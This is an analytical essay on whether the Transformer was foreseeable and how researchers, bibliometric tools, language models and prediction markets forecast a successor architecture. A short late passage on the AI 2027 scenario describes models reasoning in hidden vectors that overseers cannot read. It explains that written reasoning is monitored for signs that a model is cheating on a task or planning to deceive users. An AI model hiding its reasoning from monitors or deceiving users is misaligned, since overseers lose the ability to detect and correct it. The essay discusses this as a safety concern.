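The tutorial would start with models that count short runs of words. These handle rare combinations badly, so the next model represents words as vectors, which lets it treat "king" and "queen" alike. It still uses only a few words at a time, so the tutorial adds convolutions, then convolutions with gaps, which cover a wider span. Information from distant words now has to pass through many layers without being lost, so the next network, the MLP-Mixer, connects every position to every other with fixed weights. Fixed weights can't adapt to the sentence, so the following step makes them depend on the input. This leads to self-attention with queries,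 keys and values, and the tutorial then adds position signals and multiple heads.

The Transformer would have been highly foreseeable if people could have reasoned this way in 2016, but Branwen calls this account an "imaginary history" for teaching and says that the real one involved a huge amount of trial and error. The order of the steps also depends on hindsight. One step, the MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, four years after the Transformer. In his debate with Christiano that year, Branwen said that researchers seemed to reach such networks by asking how much of a Transformer they could remove. The tutorial also leaves out other repairs that looked equally reasonable at each stage, such as better gates, an external memory or a faster recurrence, so its readers never have to choose among them.

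In one respect, the reconstruction makes the invention look harder than it was. Branwen considers the step to queries, keys and values the "single trickiest", and suggests a detour through a cruder form of attention that looks at only one word. The step is large from convolutions, but researchers made it gradually because they started from recurrent networks. Bahdanau's decoder already used its state as a query in 2014, Sukhbaatar and colleagues separated matching from content in 2015, and Daniluk and colleagues had explicit keys and values by February 2017. The Transformer's inventors still had to apply the scheme to every word of a sentence and repeat it in every layer.

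A fairer test of foreseeability would be to take the papers available in May 2017, list every fix they proposed for each known fault, and count the resulting designs a forecaster would have had to consider. Self-attention would certainly be on the list, but nothing in Branwen's tutorial gives a reason to rank it first. He expects that even readers who followed every step would still be surprised by what Transformers can do with billions of parameters.

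## Can research papers show a shift in architecture before it happens?

A forecaster reading individual papers in May 2017 would have found several possible designs but no way to rank them. If researchers lose confidence in a method before its replacement arrives, counting what they cite or write across thousands of papers might show the change.

### Citations come too late

The best-known citation measure is the disruption index, which Kim and colleagues set out to improve. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed it for patents in 2017, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. The score is D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k), where n_i is the number of later papers that cite a work but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If a paper makes its references obsolete, later researchers should cite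 it without them, which moves D towards 1, while continued citation of the references alongside the paper moves D towards −1.

All three counts depend on papers published after the one being scored. Researchers usually count citations over five years. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) explains that this gives papers of different ages the same time to collect them. The score of a paper from June 2017 is therefore complete only in the second quarter of 2022. A shorter window gives an earlier but less reliable score. In *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) describe four example papers whose scores researchers had followed over time. One score took five years to settle, and two still seemed to be changing after 15.

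Even a reader who waits for citations to accumulate might learn little from D, because n_k pulls most scores towards zero. Suppose that 1,000 later papers cite a new design alone (n_i), 200 cite it with its references (n_j), and 50,000 cite only the references (n_k), which include the famous LSTM paper. D is then 800 / 51,200, or 0.016. Perversely, n_k also raises negative scores, so a paper can look more disruptive because more papers ignored it. In an example from Leibel and Bornmann, a paper with an n_i of 10 and an n_j of 90 scores −0.80 if n_k is 0, but −0.40 if n_k is 100.

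Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested the original disruption index and seven variants on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often a paper honoured by a major prize or a list of breakthroughs scores higher than a randomly chosen one. On average across five kinds of honour, the honoured paper scored higher 47% of the time on the original index, slightly worse than chance, and 95% of the time on a plain citation count. Prizes are given for more than disruption, so this is a rough test.

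Part of the trouble may be that the index mixes displacement with reuse. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that it captures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, which is close to what someone studying architectures wants to know. But Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that 74% of the citations that count as disruptive cite a paper without citing either its sources or the work that builds on it. Such citations mostly reflect the reuse of a ready-made component. The Transformer paper cites layer normalisation, a way of rescaling the numbers in a network, this way. It cites the LSTM along with many of the LSTM's extensions. Fang and Evans classify that pattern as citing a foundation, although the Transformer was meant to replace the LSTM.

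### What abstracts take for granted

Abstracts are available as soon as a paper appears. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko used them in *Citations Are Late* (October 2026) to look for the shift away from recurrent networks. They collected 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022 and used keywords to select 23,567 about sequence modelling. Another 7,367, on subjects where the choice of architecture matters little, served as a control.

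A language model, GPT-4o mini, read each paper's title and abstract and recorded the paper's type of architecture. It also judged whether the method assumed recurrence, whether the paper disputed the need for recurrence, and whether it reported recurrence's limitations. An LSTM with attention counted as assuming recurrence, because it still processed sequences mainly through recurrence. The model was instructed not to use outside knowledge and to support each judgement with a word-for-word quotation.

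The group turned these judgements into quarterly shares, smoothed over two quarters. A fourth signal measured how much the mix of architectures changed from one quarter to the next. The group set the alarm rule before running the detection. After a baseline period, a signal would trigger an alarm if it exceeded its baseline average by more than two standard deviations for two quarters in a row. For example, if a share had a baseline average of 20% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the threshold would be 50%.

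They then ran the same procedure on 35,265 computer vision papers from 2010 to 2019. In that field, deep convolutional networks replaced hand-designed image features after a network called AlexNet succeeded in 2012.

| | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old method | 43% in 2016, 7% in 2022 | 45% in 2010, 1% in 2019 |
| Share of the new method | 0% to 47% | 0% to about 79% |
| Breakthrough | Second quarter of 2017 | Fourth quarter of 2012 |
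| First alarm | First quarter of 2016 | First quarter of 2013 |
| Alarm relative to breakthrough | 5 quarters before | 1 quarter after |
| Lead over the disruption index | 25 quarters | 19 quarters |

The labels are reasonably good. Two people independently labelled about 100 of the language abstracts without seeing the model's answers. Where both thought the question applied, they agreed 92% of the time on whether the method relied on recurrence. They agreed less often on whether the question applied. After the group settled the disagreements, the majority label from a panel of language models matched the final human label for 74% of 97 papers, and for 88% of the papers to which the question applied.

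Reading papers for meaning also revealed differences that counting words missed. Only about a quarter of the papers that departed from recurrence contained the word "transformer". Word counts also don't help distinguish between papers that all contain words associated with the new approach. Among those papers, a score based on the type of method still correctly identified which of two papers relied on recurrence 79% of the time, judged by the human labels.

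### A long lead and a short one

The method detected the shift to the Transformer five quarters before the Transformer paper appeared. It led the disruption index by 25 quarters, but 20 of those come from the index's five-year window, so any method that gave a result on the day the paper appeared would have led the index by 20. In vision, the method detected the shift one quarter after AlexNet.

The comparison also makes the index look more useful than it was. Someone could first have computed it for the Transformer's cohort in the second quarter of 2022, but it would not have indicated a shift even then. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried three citation measures, and all stayed near zero throughout the shift. Bahdanau's paper scored 0.10 and BERT −0.06. The Transformer paper had no usable score because the citation database had split its record into fragments.

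A fairer comparison is with other measures that need no waiting. The group tried several, including counts of words such as "attention", how unexpected a paper's wording was, and an adaptation of Kim and colleagues' measure. None produced an alarm for the language shift. The word-count test was uneven, however. All of its control papers contained the counted words, compared with 26% of the papers on sequence modelling, so it was bound to fail at telling the two groups apart.

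### What could a reader have concluded in 2016?

A rise in the share of papers assuming recurrence triggered the alarm in early 2016. The share had averaged about 20% in the baseline period and peaked at about 61% in the quarter of the alarm. Anyone watching the chart would have seen recurrent networks replacing older statistical methods and would reasonably have expected the trend to continue.

A reader at the time could not have known that this was the peak. The estimate for that quarter used only 97 papers, so the true share could have been between 52% and 71%. The next quarter's range, 48% to 62%, overlapped with it, so even then a reader could not have told a decline from chance.

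The shares of papers disputing recurrence or reporting its limitations rose but never crossed their thresholds, even though Kalchbrenner, Gehring and others were criticizing step-by-step processing by late 2016. A share gives every paper the same weight, so a handful of papers from the groups building alternatives barely changes it when hundreds of others simply use an LSTM. Anyone trying to foresee the need for a new architecture would have learned far more from Kalchbrenner's list of requirements than from the chart.

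The exact date of the alarm also depends partly on the rule. The baseline apparently ran from 2013 to the end of 2015, in which case the alarm could not have come before the first quarter of 2016. The share had already been about 60% in the quarter before. When the group varied the settings, the alarm came between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016 in 74% of the combinations and not at all in the rest. Because the rule requires two quarters in a row, a monitor running at the time would have had to wait for the spring's papers, which leaves a lead of about a year.

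A bigger problem is that such a rule gives a warning for any method that quickly becomes popular, including methods that last. The Transformer's share rose from nothing to 47%. Applied to papers that assume the Transformer, the rule would very probably have given a warning within a few years of 2017, but nothing has since displaced the Transformer as it displaced recurrence. Popularity could still be a weak warning sign, because a method has to become dominant before another can displace it. To measure how weak, someone would have to collect many methods that reached a similar peak and count how many declined soon afterwards.

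Ustyuzhanin and colleagues studied two cases and acknowledge choosing both because the shifts are known to have happened. The signal to watch also differed between the cases. In vision, the first alarm came from papers disputing the old method, while the share of papers taking that method for granted only declined. A forecaster watching four signals without knowing the outcome would have had to decide which alarms to believe.

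Hindsight also influenced the choice of which belief to study. The group defends this choice by pointing out that reliance on recurrence could have been defined before Transformers existed. They also had a language model list the papers' assumptions without telling it what to look for. Recurrence emerged as one of 16 clusters, but it ranked eleventh in size, behind assumptions about matters such as training and evaluation, and nothing in 2016 singled it out as the assumption that would soon be abandoned.

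The labelling models were trained on text written long after the shift. The 38 positive labels checked in language and the 41 in vision all had a supporting quotation, which limits the problem. But the group concedes that such models may still give certain phrases more weight than a reader at the time would have. They suggest using models whose training data stop before the period studied, and testing the method on a shift that is still undecided.

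The group claims to have anticipated a shift only in the language case, and says that more shifts must be studied to establish a rule. Even that claim seems too strong. The method detected the LSTM's success in early 2016, but the group inferred that this success would soon end because it knew what happened in 2017.

### Forecasts from networks of concepts

Other researchers try to predict which ideas will appear together in future papers. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers published between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, which gave almost 18 million links. Ten methods then used the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021.

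The usual score for such rankings is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that becomes linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best methods reached 0.93, and more than 0.99 when the task was to find pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

These figures are less useful to a forecaster than they look. If 2% of the 10 million pairs become linked, an AUC of 0.93 means that the average pair that becomes linked ranks below about 690,000 pairs that don't. Predictions at the top of the list may be much better than this average suggests, but the AUC doesn't measure them separately. Much of the success also comes from predicting that popular concepts, such as "neural network" and "deep learning", will keep gaining links. A formula that just adds up the number of links each concept in a pair already has beat some of the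 learned models.

The test also gave the methods information that a real forecaster would not have. Krenn and colleagues built their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it included concepts that had no links in the earlier network. According to Valente (2022), in *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*, the competition that produced many of the methods started from the literature up to 2017, by which time the Transformer had already been published.

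Such a network probably couldn't have pointed to the Transformer in 2016, even with better algorithms. Attention, translation, recurrence and convolution had all appeared together in earlier papers, so there was hardly a new link to predict. The Transformer was new because of what it left out, notably recurrence. Its abstract mentions recurrence to say that the model dispenses with it, but a network of this kind records that mention as a link between attention and recurrence, the same link that Bahdanau's work had created by combining them.

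Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that they predict links only between known concepts and that their predictions don't indicate how important a link is. They leave the generation of new concepts to future work. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) addresses importance by predicting how many citations a new pair of concepts will attract. The pairs that its network ranked highest later received more than a thousand times the average number of citations, although that average was only 0.029.

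Later work has mainly improved the scores on much the same task. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) predicted links between concepts in quantum computing with an AUC of about 0.95, and also predicted how strong the links would become. Despite the title, they state that they forecast a precondition of breakthroughs, not the breakthroughs themselves.

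*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with pairs of concepts from three computing conferences, half of which were later both linked and cited. Several language models working together scored 0.68 to 0.75 on a measure that accounts for both missed pairs and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. When the training data came only from earlier years, it lacked 28% to 51% of the tested concepts, and the scores fell to 0.62 to 0.64. These lower scores are the relevant ones because unfamiliar concepts matter most for a new architecture.

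### Growing topics

Predicting which existing topics will grow is easier. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, divided the literature into small communities of related papers and forecast which would grow exceptionally fast over three years. Their forecasts met the standard set by a US intelligence research programme in six of nine major fields, and in ten of eleven disciplines within computing. A forecast like this might have shown in 2016 that neural translation was about to expand, but it would not have shown whether the field would go on to use LSTMs, convolutions or attention.

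*Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), a doctoral thesis, looks for topics that don't have a name yet. It found that research combining existing topics speeds up before a new topic emerges between them. According to Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, the resulting system correctly matched up to 86% of its predictions to topics that later appeared, though the share was lower in recent years. The system produces a cluster of parent topics. For the Transformer, these might have been attention, translation and sequence modelling, which would identify the research area but not the design.

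Gracia also explains why it's hard to know how well any of these tools work. In a survey of public sources, he found no commercial provider or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics. He proposes sealing a list of 20 topics in advance, fixing the rule for success, and comparing the result with a random draw from the same candidates. In a test on medical papers from past years, 85 of the 120 topics his detector chose tripled in volume within three years and reached at least 100 papers a year, compared with about 27 expected from a random draw. He had developed the detector knowing the outcomes, so the real test will come in 2029 and 2030, when he opens the sealed lists.

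In his opening example, the detector, run on old data, dates the rise of a hepatitis C drug to July 2011, more than two years before its approval. The database then held eight papers on the drug, all under its code name. The drug already existed, and the detector picked up that people were starting to write about it, which is what early detection usually means. An equivalent for architectures might have detected the Transformer in late 2017, which would be valuable, but it could not have done so in 2016.

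### Forecasts in words

Language models can state a prediction as a proposed method, so they could at least name a specific design. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on 52 topics in machine learning and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue in the following months. With the best combination of model and prompt, at least one of the five matched a later paper in 95% of cases.

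That number mostly reflects how easy it is to be right with a general prediction. The older Qwen2.5 models, which had the highest scores, also made the broadest predictions. Across all the forecasts that Li and colleagues rated for breadth, about 21% of the most specific found a match, compared with 41% of the most general. In 2016, it would have been safe to forecast that researchers would improve attention for translation, but more useful to forecast that they would remove recurrence and stack six layers of self-attention. Li and colleagues leave open whether the models can make precise and novel predictions.

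Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a design can be named in advance, in *PreScience*. They showed language models the earlier papers that had most influenced a real AI paper and asked them to write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model rated how similar the results were to the real paper's, from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, and submitting one of the influential papers scored 4.3. The best system, an agent based on GPT-5 that could search the earlier literature, averaged 5.9.

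Some individual results were much better. One real paper showed that a direction in a model's internal activity indicates whether a question can be answered from the given text. Given six earlier papers, the agent proposed nearly the same method and scored 9. So a model can sometimes work out a specific design once it has the right earlier papers. But choosing those papers is a large part of the invention, and here the choice came from the future paper itself. Systems did poorly when Ajith and colleagues asked them to predict which earlier papers a given team would draw on next.

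They also tested forecasts of how each topic's share of AI papers would change over a year. The best simple method explained 17% of the variation between topics, and extending a straight line explained 15%.

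## How well do experts and prediction markets forecast architectures?

An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper may explain why neither concept networks nor language models can reliably name a new design in advance. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods. In its simplest form, the argument is that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Suppose someone in 2016 had predicted a translation network with six layers of self-attention, separate queries, keys and values, eight heads and a signal for position. That person would already have described the invention and could have started building it.

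The argument leaves room for some forecasts. People can have a design without knowing that it will work, as Uszkoreit's group did when it had the idea of dropping recurrence many months before its models beat LSTMs. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecaster can therefore say what a successor will have to do well, how likely one is by a given date, and whether the current architecture will last. People have been betting on the last question since at least 2020.

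### The wager between Frankle and Rush

The best-known bet is one that the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made in 2022. Frankle bet that "a Transformer-like model" would still be the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it would not. The quoted wording is from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a betting question that follows the wager.

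Rush explained his side of the bet to Chris Potts of Stanford in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He had become interested in S4, an early state-space model that did well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about Transformers in five years and concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important in the core design had. He bet on change because he was optimistic about science and hoped that someone in a lab with a small budget could still find something radically new.

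Yet by October 2022 Rush expected to lose the wager. Training a very large model means collecting hardware and building software years ahead, so developers avoid big changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers adapt their products to the Transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Rush called the wager a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. He also thought it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the most capable. On this view, better architectures probably exist, but their existence is a poor reason to expect one to replace the Transformer soon.

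Frankle relied on history, pointing out in Latent Space's 2023 podcast *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity* that convolutional networks were still in use and that recurrent networks had lasted for decades. When the hosts asked what would replace the Transformer if he lost, he answered, "If I knew that I'd be working on it", which is Popper's argument. He was as confident in November 2024 on Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 47*. According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary, he said that good architectures take roughly a generation to find and that a sudden replacement would be "ahistorical".

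This history supports Frankle less than it seems to. The LSTM was published twenty years before the Transformer, but the LSTM with attention had been the standard choice in language research for only about two years when the Transformer appeared. The wager is about which architecture leads, and an architecture can lead only briefly even though it stays in use somewhere for a long time.

Frankle's bet also suited his work as chief scientist of MosaicML, which helped customers train models and had just released its own Transformer. Rush, who worked part-time at Hugging Face, bet against the architecture that the company was best known for distributing.

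### How the odds moved

Two websites let the public forecast whether Transformers will keep their lead. Metaculus collects probability estimates, and Manifold lets people bet with play money. On Metaculus, the users will_aldred and elifland opened a question in May 2024 on whether Transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Each site also had an older question with an earlier deadline: Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which closed in December 2025, and Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art). The table gives the forecast probability that Transformers would still lead at each deadline.

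| Site | Deadline | Date of forecast | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | December 2025 | October 2024 | 85% | 61 |
| Metaculus | December 2025 | January 2025 | 87% | 62 |
| Metaculus | December 2025 | November 2025 | 94% | 66 |
| Manifold | January 2026 | December 2024 | 68% | 55 |
| Manifold | January 2026 | December 2025 | 97% | 70 |
| will_aldred and elifland (Metaculus) | January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
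| Metaculus | January 2027 | 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | January 2027 | From November 2025 | 98% | 19–20 |
| Manifold | January 2027 | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | January 2027 | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

The odds rose on every question, but odds like these rise even if nobody learns anything, because a rival has less time left to win. Suppose traders saw the same small risk every month. A 68% chance that no rival wins in 12 months then means a 96.8% chance for each month, since 0.968¹² is about 0.68. With a month to go, the odds should be about 97%, which is where Manifold's market stood in December 2025. So traders could have held the same view of the monthly risk all year.

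The same calculation gives a different result for the questions that end in 2027. If the monthly risk had stayed the same, the 72% on Metaculus in October 2024 would have risen to about 84% by November 2025. It rose to 98%, so the forecasters there had become much more confident. Manifold's 56% in August 2025 would have risen to about 74% by April 2026, but it reached only 64%, so the traders there had become slightly less confident that Frankle would win.

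The 34-point gap between Metaculus (98%) and Manifold (64%) is hard to justify, because the two sites asked almost the same question. The wager's phrase "Transformer-like" is broader than Metaculus's "transformer models", so if anything Manifold should have had the higher odds. Anyone who believed the 98% could have bought shares on Manifold at 64 and earned 56% in under nine months. Few did, partly because Manifold uses play money. That so few did is a reason not to read much into either number, and fewer than two dozen people produced the Metaculus forecast.

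A more basic problem is that all these questions were asked after the Transformer had become the leading architecture. Transformers and their descendants still led when the two older questions closed, so forecasters who favoured them did well. But a forecaster who always picks the current leader will be right nearly every time until another architecture replaces it. If Metaculus had asked in 2016 whether LSTMs would still lead in language at the end of 2018, most experts would probably have said yes, judging by the advice Manning was giving students. The sites' good record therefore doesn't show that their users could foresee a new architecture displacing the leader.

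### When is a model "Transformer-like"?

Abhinav Venigalla, Frankle's colleague at MosaicML, told Latent Space that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention. This became a serious question once developers began to build hybrids, though it had sounded like a technicality in 2023.

Whether Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI published in 2026, counts as a Transformer depends on the definition. According to the newsletter erogol, 69 of its 93 attention layers use a form of linear attention and the other 24 use full attention. Kimi K3 is a Transformer if linear attention counts, but not if most layers have to use full attention.

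Other questions on Manifold have more precise rules. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* asks about a new design by the end of 2026. Kimi K3 would probably count as follows:

| Question | Rule | Kimi K3 |
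|---|---|---|
| Frankle–Rush wager | "Transformer-like" | Probably a Transformer |
| Transformers in the lead by 2026 | A Transformer if still recognisable as a modified one | A Transformer |
| First AGI | A Transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between positions | A Transformer |
| New architecture in 2026 | New if it significantly combines a Transformer with something else and is much better in some important respect | Possibly new |

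The same model could count as a Transformer in one market and as a break with the Transformer in another. Traders on the last question put the chance of a new architecture at 39% in September 2025, and Manifold showed 27% in April 2026, but even a high chance there would have been compatible with a high chance of Frankle winning.

The 2026 question has the most useful rule for identifying another change like that of 2017. To count against the Transformer, a model must differ from it at least as much as the Transformer differs from recurrent networks, and borderline cases are decided in the Transformer's favor. People could still dispute how the rule applies, since linear attention can be written as a recurrent network.

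Rush has settled a few cases of what counts as a Transformer. A trader who asked him reports on Manifold that he would count a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, if the experts are Transformers. Rush was less sure about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine all parts of the output together. Many of these use self-attention, and he told the CS224U podcast that he would have to discuss them with Frankle.

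With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win. The bet's wording helps him because "Transformer-like" is a broad term. The leading American developers also don't publish their full architectures, so Rush would struggle to show that their best models aren't Transformer-like. But even if Rush loses the bet, he may have been partly right about the science, because some large models now rely heavily on fixed-size states of the kind that interested him in S4.

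### The record of named successors

Forecasts that a specific architecture would replace the leading one have done much worse than forecasts that the leader would last. Nobody has kept a full list of these successor forecasts, so the ones people remember are a biased sample, but they failed in different and instructive ways.

Capsule networks were supposed to replace convolutional networks for images. A convolutional network is good at detecting features such as edges but can fail to capture how they fit together. Hinton's design grouped artificial neurons into "capsules" that also recorded properties such as size and position, and a routing procedure decided which capsules in the next layer should receive each output. According to Air Street Press, people called the idea "potentially revolutionary". The weakness was real, but researchers found simpler ways around it, such as training on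 altered copies of each image. Capsule networks also had to start without the pretrained models that researchers had built up over years for convolutional networks.

Bai and colleagues had better evidence in 2018 when they recommended convolutional networks for sequences. But they had compared these networks with recurrent networks, the previous leader, and not with the Transformer, which was the more important competitor.

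In 2023 Venigalla expected attention to disappear, leaving only simple layers that multiply by fixed weights. He reasoned that researchers had already simplified the architecture so much that little else was left to remove. Frankle replied that architectures might get more complicated instead. The hybrids of 2025 and 2026, which mix layer types, gates and memory rules, are closer to Frankle's guess.

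State-space models have done best. Mamba followed S4, and developers started to mix such layers with attention. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post by Dubach from March 2026, lists several hybrids in use. Jamba, from AI21, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and runs three times as fast as a comparable Transformer. But Dubach also cites a survey that found only Transformers among the ten best models on each major benchmark. The people who expected state-space models to matter were right, but so far these models have not replaced attention, as some had predicted they would.

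Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, has proposed an improved version called xLSTM. According to the description of a July 2025 broadcast in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about lstm*, it rivals Transformers while using a tenth of the energy to run. Hochreiter is a leading authority on recurrent networks, but he also co-founded a company, NXAI, to develop the design. The promised advantage of xLSTM is in running a trained model, whereas researchers adopted the Transformer mainly because it was faster to train.

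Diffusion language models may not be real candidates to replace the Transformer. LLaDA, one such model, is itself a Transformer that learns and produces text in a new way, so its success would change the training method and leave the architecture largely in place. Dubach calls diffusion models the "wild card" and reports that LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, matches a Transformer of the same size from Meta. Diffusion models can write quickly because they fill in many words at once, and Google's Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens a second.

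Air Street Press concludes from such cases that a successor must fix a fault that more data and computation can't, run well on existing hardware, and beat the old method by enough to justify the switch. In 2017, this rule would have ruled out capsule networks, but it would not have separated the Transformer from the convolutional translation systems, because both removed step-by-step processing and suited GPUs.

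Theory can narrow the range of likely designs a little further. Dubach cites a proof that exact self-attention must take time proportional to the square of the text's length, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Alman and Yu prove that attention can do some tasks that are impossible for any method whose computing time grows substantially more slowly with the text's length. Together, the proofs suggest that any substantially faster replacement will be unable to do some of what attention does, which favours hybrids over full replacements. This forecast is compatible with Popper's argument because it describes a class of designs without specifying one.

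However, not all the theorems Dubach lists as limits on the Transformer are specific to it. One shows that a language model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must sometimes state falsehoods. This applies to any architecture, so it is no reason to expect a successor to the Transformer.

### What experts expect now

In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". As Dubach quotes him, he expected a gain as big as the one from LSTMs to Transformers. He added that AI models were finally good enough to help with the search.

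Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, read this as an admission that larger models alone won't lead to AGI, which Marcus had argued for years. Altman's other remarks don't fit that reading. In February 2026, at TreeHacks, a programming competition at Stanford, he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). In what seems to have been a later talk at Stanford, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called it "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of language models. He apparently thinks a new architecture would help but isn't needed to reach AGI.

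Altman set no deadline, so his forecast can't be proved wrong. He also didn't say how to measure the gain, and estimates of the gain from LSTMs to Transformers range from about 7-fold to 77-fold. A new design that cut training computation by a factor of 20 could confirm his forecast or fall well short of it, depending on the estimate. A testable version could be that by the end of 2030, an independent group will match a well-tuned Transformer's loss with a tenth of the computation, at a budget of at least 10²³ operations.

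Some of the people who built the Transformer are also impatient with it. Llion Jones, who tested variants of the original model, is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that researches alternatives. A Hacker News discussion in October 2025 was titled *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers*. This is mainly evidence of what Jones wants to work on. His impatience makes a better architecture more likely only if it leads a capable researcher to look for one.

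Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026, saying that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. A question on Manifold quotes his view that Transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology the field will need. He then founded Core Automation to pursue other approaches, so he has a financial reason to say this. But he also gave up a senior position to act on his belief, which makes it more credible. His complaint about large laboratories also matches Rush's explanation of why a better design might be slow to take over.

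The same page describes the milder position of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, for example in memory or continuous learning, but he also expects large models to be a key part of the final system. This is a cautious forecast about architecture, because better memory could come from a new design, a new training method or a separate database.

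The most specific forecast is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. In it, a leading company's models start reasoning in hidden vectors in March 2027, whereas current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text and read them back. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, so a model that passed such vectors back to itself could preserve far more of its work from one step to the next.

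This would bring back a form of recurrence, along with its slow training. *AI 2027* gives the slow training as one reason developers had not yet adopted the method, and predicts that the method will become worthwhile as techniques improve. Researchers at Meta had already published a small-scale version in December 2024. The scenario therefore predicts when a known method will be adopted, much as someone in 2016 might have predicted the spread of self-attention.

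The change would matter for safety because developers read written reasoning for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning to deceive its users. Written steps don't always reflect what the model computes, but people can't read a list of 4,096 numbers at all without special tools. Asking the model for a summary would help only if the summary were honest.

### Can past discoveries date the next one?

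In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander tried to estimate when the next big change would come, without saying what it would be. He was arguing against the belief that AGI must be far off because it needs something other than today's language models. He listed the landmarks that led to these models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

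He then applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for T years can be expected to last about T more. One way to derive it is to treat the present as a random moment between two discoveries. The chance that the next one comes within x years is then

P = x / (T + x)

Nine years had passed since the Transformer, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within the next nine years and a 25% chance (3 / 12) within three. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which was 16 years old by Alexander's list, the chance is about 25% within five years. He concluded that even people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of AGI around 2030.

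The obvious test is to apply the formula in the middle of 2017, just before the Transformer. The answer depends on which clock the forecaster starts:

| Starting point | Years elapsed | Chance of a successor within two years |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM published, 1997 | 20 | 9% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 7 | 22% |
| LSTMs translate whole sentences, 2014 | 3 | 40% |

Within two years the Transformer had replaced the LSTM in most language research. One case isn't enough to tell which starting date was right for counting the years since the last breakthrough, and each was a sensible choice beforehand. Alexander's present estimate also depends on the starting date. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a comparable breakthrough, only two years had passed when he made it, and the chance of another within three years rises from 25% to 60%.

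His list also mixes architectures with training methods. If new architectures arrive at random about every 20 years (the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer), the chance of one within three years is 14%. If they arrive about every seven years (the gap between deep learning and the Transformer), it is 35%. Alexander's 25% lies between these figures and is a reasonable rough guess. It is enough to answer someone who is certain that a new paradigm is decades away, but it doesn't help a researcher decide where to look.

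The formula also concerns discovery, whereas market questions usually concern adoption. In November 2025 it gave a 12% chance of a new paradigm before January 2027, while Metaculus forecasters gave only a 2% chance that Transformers would lose their lead by then. Both could be right, because adoption can lag discovery by years. The LSTM took well over a decade to succeed in language, though the Transformer took little more than a year. Alexander expects the next delay to be short, since most of the time between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies now have the computers to do that.

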